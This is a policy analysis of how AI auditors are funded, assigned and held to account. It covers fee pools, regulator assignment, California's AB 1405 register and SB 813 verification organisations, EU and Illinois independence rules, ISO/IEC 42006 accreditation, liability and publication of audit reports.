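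A milder rule keeps the audit firm but changes the partner in charge. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, studied US public companies from 2008 to 2014. They found no evidence that audit quality declined the longer a partner stayed, and little evidence that a new partner's fresh look improved it. After a change of partner, audit hours rose and fees fell. *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* found that reports took longer and that fees rose rather than fell, so the effect on fees is unsettled.

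AI auditors may have even more to learn about a new client than accountants do. A new auditor of the bank must understand the scoring model, the letter generator, the log and the contracts among three companies. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where getting to know a client takes a lot of work, an outside body should assign auditors for longer than a year. A fixed term of three to five years, which the client can't shorten or extend, would keep most of that knowledge while removing the reward for pleasing the client.

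### Fee pools and assignment by a regulator

AI assessors are currently funded by a mixture of donations and payments from developers. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives but recommend none, because little evidence shows how well they work. They wanted progress by the end of 2026. Under the main new mandate, in Illinois, developers still hire their own auditors.

Alternatively, an independent body could pay auditors from a levy on all developers. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $500,000 from the smallest company that the Illinois law covers, with revenue of $500 million. That would fund an audit at the lowest of the four assurance levels, and larger companies would contribute far more. The pool could also cover the extra work when a difficult finding takes twice as long as planned, which a client would be reluctant to fund. But developers could still pick lenient auditors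 if they kept the right to choose. And if the industry ran the pool, the companies could collectively underfund it or favour auditors who cause no trouble.

Having a regulator assign auditors stops developers from choosing their own, and the Gujarat results make this the alternative with the strongest evidence. California's ASSURE bill would do something similar. But auditors would then want to please the regulator. A government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals might prefer lenient auditors, while a government hostile to a developer could assign it a harsh one to harm it. Choosing auditors by lot from a list of qualified firms would limit this risk if the list is long enough. A developer should be able to object to an auditor that also works for a competitor, but not to choose the replacement.

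### Insurers and buyers

An insurer has a financial reason to want an accurate audit. If it covers the bank against claims from wrongly refused applicants and the audit is too favourable, the insurer charges too little and pays out more in claims than it planned for. Brundage and colleagues therefore call insurers "natural principals for auditing services", meaning natural candidates to commission audits.

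But an insurer cares about harm only if it leads to a claim. An applicant who believes the false reason in her letter won't sue, so the insurer loses nothing. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies. The insurer could also keep the audit to itself, because knowing more than its competitors about a client's risks is worth money.

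Buyers also want accurate audits. A bank about to rely on a scoring model for 24,000 decisions wants to know whether it works and, unlike the seller, gains nothing from a flattering report. The main obstacle is cost. If 20 banks use the same model and a thorough audit costs €200,000, each could pay €10,000, but each would rather let the other 19 pay. A shared contract or an industry association could solve this, but the auditor would still need access to the software company's files and would be working for the banks, not their applicants.

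### Public money and non-profits

A publicly funded auditor doesn't have to find clients, so it can examine things that nobody would pay to have examined, such as whether people refused a loan are told the true reasons. A government can build real expertise, as the UK AI Security Institute has done with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. They also note that governments tend to specialise in risks that match their national priorities, and publish little about their assessments. Public auditors may therefore focus on cyberattacks and weapons and leave out explanations of loan refusals. A new minister can cut their budget, and without a legal right of access they need developers' cooperation as much as private auditors do.

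A non-profit could also refuse all fees and accept only computing credits, which let it test a developer's AI models without paying. This is appealing because the auditor can't profit from the credits, and no salary depends on keeping the developer happy. Such a group would lose no income directly if it lost the developer's goodwill, so the yearly profit in the model is zero. METR, which takes no fees from developers, comes close to this arrangement.

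An auditor funded by donations can still have something to lose, because a developer can withdraw the credits and early access that the auditor needs for its work. Credits can also limit the scope of an audit, for example if they cover 1,000 test runs when a proper test needs 10,000. Donors have interests too, such as shares in AI companies or strong views about the danger of AI. Donations are also unlikely to pay for yearly audits of thousands of banks. Donation funding suits a few expert groups that examine a few developers, provided the groups disclose what they receive and the developer can't end their access because of a finding.

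The Gujarat package (a levy, auditors assigned for several years, and a second auditor who repeats one audit in five) looks practical for routine audits of logs and labels. The repeats would add about 20% to the cost. For frontier developers, the levy and long assignments would still help, but repeat checks would work only for questions with a definite answer, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised.

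## Rules and bodies that hold auditors to account

In California, anyone can currently sell AI audits. From 1 January 2029, auditors will have to register with the state, at least for audits of compliance with state law. The EU, Illinois and the international standards bodies have their own rules on who may audit. Most of these rules deal with auditors' independence, and few make anyone responsible for checking whether an auditor did the work properly.

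### California's register of auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open an online register. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with California law. That would probably include checking whether an image generator embeds the hidden disclosures that the state's AI Transparency Act requires. It probably wouldn't include checking whether a bank keeps its own promise to log every decision, unless state law also required the logging.

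To register, an auditor must pay an annual fee, list the California laws it audits against and describe its procedures. It must also name the standards it applies and give the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable, though it may black out trade secrets. The agency publishes this information. The law doesn't require the agency to test an auditor's competence before issuing a registration number.

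A registered auditor must avoid any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. "Reasonable compensation" for the audit doesn't count as such an interest, so the auditee can still pay. The law also sets three narrower limits:

- Auditors may not evaluate their own work, meaning anything they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the auditee.
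- A firm may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the auditee with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Individual auditors may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the auditee while they are working on the audit.

Under the second limit, an engineer who ran a bank's log until March could not help audit it in October, but a former cashier could. The first limit does not expire, so a firm that built the logging system can't audit it even a year later.

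The auditor must give the auditee a report containing:

- the scope and objectives
- the results and the evidence behind them
- measures that would fix each deficiency, where appropriate
- whether the auditee followed its own internal safety standards, if they fall within the scope
- the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in access
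- a signed and dated statement that the audit complied with the law.

The auditor must keep the report and supporting evidence for at least ten years, long enough for an investigator to examine an audit of a system the bank has since replaced.

An audit firm may not stop its employees from reporting the firm's own violations to the attorney general, the Labor Commissioner or the agency, or punish them for doing so. This protection doesn't cover reports about the auditee, so an employee who discovers that an audited bank is giving applicants false reasons for its decisions would have to rely on another law for protection.

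The agency may investigate complaints. It can remove a violator from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. Before removing anyone, it must give written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. AB 1405 itself sets no fines.

Licensed accountants must also register, but they satisfy the rules on reports and independence if they follow California's accountancy law and the professional standards of the AICPA, the American accountants' body. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The board has disciplined accountants for a long time but probably has little experience judging tests of language models.

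Lawmakers weakened the bill in some respects before passing it. An earlier version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, an auditor could apply for such a job within days of signing the report, and that prospect might make the report more lenient. The earlier version also explicitly banned auditors from knowingly making material misrepresentations in their reports. The final law omits this ban, although a false report would surely breach its requirement of objective and impartial judgement.

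The agency may be able to restore the 12-month ban, because the law lets it adopt further independence standards. Accountants who use their own route would apparently be exempt from those standards.

### Independent verification organisations

Newsom signed SB 813 on the same day. It creates a higher status for auditors who can show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to measure them. The law calls these auditors independent verification organisations, the term also used in the Virginia study and the federal draft. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the application requirements, selection criteria and suspension procedures for these organisations, according to the statute as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

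Unlike ordinary registration, this status requires evidence of competence. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Designated organisations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but not fees that depend on the result. The grounds for suspension must include misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. Each organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding, with the first report due no sooner than 12 months after designation.

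SB 813 does not oblige any company to hire one of these organisations or to undergo an audit.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes an earlier draft, from June, that would have set up a seven-member commission to write two levels of standards for AI systems, one for complying with state law and a higher one for substantially exceeding it. The final law has no commission, and instead requires the agency to consider existing standards and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. California will therefore have criteria for choosing auditors but may have no standards of its own for them to apply.

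### Four sets of independence rules

Article 37(3) of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, sets the EU's rules for the yearly audits of very large platforms. The Illinois General Assembly wrote its rules for the audits of frontier developers, which start in 2028.

| | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | EU Digital Services Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
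| Fees that depend on the result | No explicit ban | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Other work for the auditee | No auditing of own work | General rule on conflicts | No related services for 12 months before or after | No specific rule |
| Financial ties | None that would impair independence | Must not affect judgement | No conflicts of interest | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
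| Staff who worked for the auditee | 12-month wait, if they were responsible for the subject | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Longest run as auditor | No limit | No limit | Ten consecutive years | No limit |
| Competence | Team must have the necessary skills | Applicant must demonstrate expertise | Proven expertise in risk management and technical matters | Demonstrated, including experience of using frontier-safety experts |

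A fee that depended on the audit's result would almost certainly breach AB 1405's general rule on independence, so the first row matters less than it seems.

The EU is strictest about other work that auditors do for the companies they audit. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) counts consultancy, training, system maintenance and isolated tests of content moderation as services that can disqualify an auditor, if they relate to the matters under audit. It makes an exception for the firm that audits the company's accounts. If several firms share an audit, every firm and subcontractor must be independent, but they can pool their expertise, so a large accounting firm can bring in a small team that understands recommender algorithms.

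The regulation also expects the platform to check its auditor's independence before hiring it. A platform that wants a lenient auditor has little reason to check carefully, but the audit report must include the supporting documents, so regulators can review them later. The ten-year limit is unlikely to help much, since Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent false reports.

Illinois's law bans financial interests but doesn't define the term. Brundage and colleagues point out that many frontier AI companies are in public stock indices, so an auditor may own a small part of one through an index fund. If the ban covered such holdings, it could disqualify many large audit firms.

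None of the four specifically stops an individual auditor from joining the auditee soon after the audit. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves in both directions, but accept that long ones could exclude too many of the few qualified people. They suggest recent employees of AI companies could do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors instead of leading audits.

### What accreditation covers

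Accreditation is formal recognition by a higher body that an auditor is competent and impartial. The most developed accreditation system for AI covers firms that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, such as BSI and Schellman. An accreditation body assesses these firms against a general standard for certification bodies, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and an AI supplement, ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July.

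The supplement has sections on conflicts of interest, liability, staff competence, confidentiality and the withdrawal of certificates. Nearly half of its 31 pages are about how long an audit should take, according to its contents list (ISO/IEC, 2025). This is probably because certifiers compete on price and can most easily undercut rivals by spending fewer days on an audit. BSI presents the standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI is itself a certifier and benefits if customers avoid such providers, but the danger is still real.

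A valid certificate from an accredited certifier doesn't show that a given log works, because it covers only the organisation's AI management system, according to the scope published by IEC (2025). Suppose the bank has a logging policy, a manager responsible for it and a monthly review. The certifier confirms all three and correctly issues the certificate, even though the loan system sends letters before logging them and some entries are missing.

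The accreditation body checks the certifier, the certifier checks the bank's management, and the bank is supposed to check the log. None of them has to work out a failure rate for the log, and the certificate doesn't include one.

A certifier can likewise confirm that the bank's marketing team has a rule about putting the AI icon on generated pictures, and that someone reviews compliance, without finding out whether viewers notice the icon.

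Certifying the log itself would need a different kind of scheme. ISO notes that ISO/IEC 42006 can form part of wider schemes that certify AI products, processes or services under another standard, ISO/IEC 17065. Such a scheme would also need a pass-or-fail requirement for logs. The two technical standards that might supply one are still drafts.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, modelled on the PCAOB, the US overseer of financial auditors. It would be a non-profit that writes standards, accredits auditors, inspects their work and withdraws credentials from those who fail. It could also fine auditors or refer serious cases for enforcement. The government would give final approval to its standards, but the body could pay more than government salaries, which would help it compete with AI companies and audit firms for staff.

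The proposal includes several safeguards against capture of the body. Many board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries to limit the influence of both. Several governments could appoint and remove members, and money would come from several sources, to limit the influence of any one country. However, outsiders may struggle to judge technical work, and governments that disagree about AI could block each other's appointments. A national body would be easier to set up, but other countries might not trust its findings.

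Creating the overseer would require legislation, which takes time. Meanwhile, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public reports, at least every quarter, on the number and quality of audits. They also want an accreditation programme with a basic level for all auditors and endorsements in specialities such as cybersecurity. The programme could train academics, who have many of the necessary skills, to work on audits part-time.

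The federal draft from June 2026 comes closest to putting oversight of auditors into law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a government centre would license verification organisations, set their conflict-of-interest rules and receive their results, and could suspend or revoke their licences. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed organisation twice a year.

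California's agency will have much less information about audits. AB 1405 lets it investigate after a complaint but doesn't require it to inspect any audits, and auditors don't have to send their reports to anyone but the auditee. A bank that paid for a lenient audit has no reason to complain about it, and the applicants it refused may never see the report. The audit firm's employees are therefore the most likely source of complaints, which makes their whistleblower protection one of the more important parts of the law. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the industry groups that opposed the bill, including TechNet, argued that this protection was unnecessary because existing laws already covered such employees.

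### Liability and legal protection

People who relied on a clean report that turns out to be wrong may sue the auditor for negligence, and an auditee may sue if a critical report loses it customers or lowers its share price. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors, who have far less money than developers, may refuse to examine the riskiest systems.

Suppose a firm charges €50,000 to audit the bank's log and, even if it works carefully, faces a 1% chance of having to pay €20 million in a lawsuit. Its average loss would be €200,000, four times the fee, so it should decline the job. If the law capped its liability at ten times the fee, the average loss would fall to €5,000 and the job would be worth taking. But a cap that also covered firms that never opened the log would remove much of their reason to open it.

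Brundage and colleagues want legal protection only for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice. In a dispute, the auditor would have to show that it met these conditions. They also want to avoid cases where neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm within the audit's scope. This approach suits audits of logs better than audits of explanations. A court can find out whether an auditor matched letters to log entries. But auditors have no settled method of testing explanations, so a court would lack a standard for judging that work.

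In a letter opposing AB 1405, four business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, wanted auditors to face legal and reputational consequences for misconduct and negligence. This position is compatible with protecting auditors if the protection does not cover negligence or misconduct.

Developers may suspend researchers who test a model for dangerous behaviour, because such tests can break terms of service written to stop misuse. A developer could give these researchers some protection without any new law by promising in a contract not to suspend or sue anyone who tests within agreed limits and reports problems responsibly.

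Lawmakers must also decide whether an audit should protect the audited company in court. In 2025, SB 813 would have given certified AI products a rebuttable presumption against liability, so a court would have presumed the company not liable unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified under that law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. If an applicant sued a lender for discrimination, the lender could show the court a clean audit, and the applicant could point out that the audit covered only the log. This is the better rule while audits vary so much in scope, because a presumption would have given companies a reason to seek the shallowest audit that qualified.

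### Publication and confidentiality

The four regimes differ more on publication than on independence. AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish an audit report, and the annual reports under SB 813 describe an organisation's methods and funding instead of its findings. Illinois and the EU both make companies publish audit reports with confidential material removed. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that doesn't get a fully positive report has one month to state what it will do about the auditor's recommendations, and must justify any it rejects.

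Companies have good reasons to keep some findings private. A report might describe an unfixed security flaw, or explain how to delete log entries without leaving a trace. Companies will also show auditors less if they expect everything they show to become public. Illinois therefore exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers held by state authorities from freedom-of-information requests.

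The company usually decides what to redact. In Illinois, the developer must describe and justify its redactions, but it could still call an embarrassing finding a trade secret. A framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 suggests that an independent evaluator read the full version of a developer's own risk report and comment publicly on whether the redactions were appropriate and how much they mattered. The evaluator could also publish concerns about the developer's conduct, as long as it revealed no confidential details. Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputes over redactions to arbitration.

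The earlier draft of AB 1405 had confidentiality rules. An auditor could disclose a client's information in response to a subpoena or a regulator's inquiry, for example, but had no general permission to approach a regulator unprompted. The final law has no such rules, so the auditor's contract with the client will largely determine what the auditor may reveal. A bank could require its auditor to keep confidential everything the law doesn't force the auditor to disclose.

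### Does a register without standards mislead buyers?

Industry groups objected that California was registering auditors before anyone had agreed what a good AI audit is. The Business Software Alliance said the field lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. At a Senate hearing in July 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce warned that a register without clear standards would lead to uneven audits and distrust, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025).

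This problem could arise under the final law. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". They must display their registration number in all advertising. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but auditors don't have to say so in their advertisements. A bank looking for an auditor could easily mistake "Registered AI Auditor No. 214" for a licence that the firm had to earn.

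Supporters replied that a new profession needs a structure in which standards can develop. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, argued that a register would help businesses that had never commissioned an audit to find and compare auditors. After the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step, but agreed that safety audits work best against a defined standard.

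The objectors' position would be stronger if they had supported a body to write the standards. TechNet, which feared conflicting rules in different states, opposed the version of SB 813 that would have created one. The Chamber of Commerce opposed that version unless lawmakers amended it. The Chamber doubted that seven people could understand every industry that uses AI, and preferred established standards organisations with thousands of experts. But those organisations work slowly, and companies would meanwhile keep buying audits from unregistered firms.

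The register seems better than nothing, provided buyers understand how little a registration number proves. In a 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, advised that auditors without agreed standards should show their work so that others can evaluate it. AB 1405 partly achieves this. It makes auditors' procedures public but not their audits, so buyers will be able to compare the methods auditors promise to use but not their completed work.
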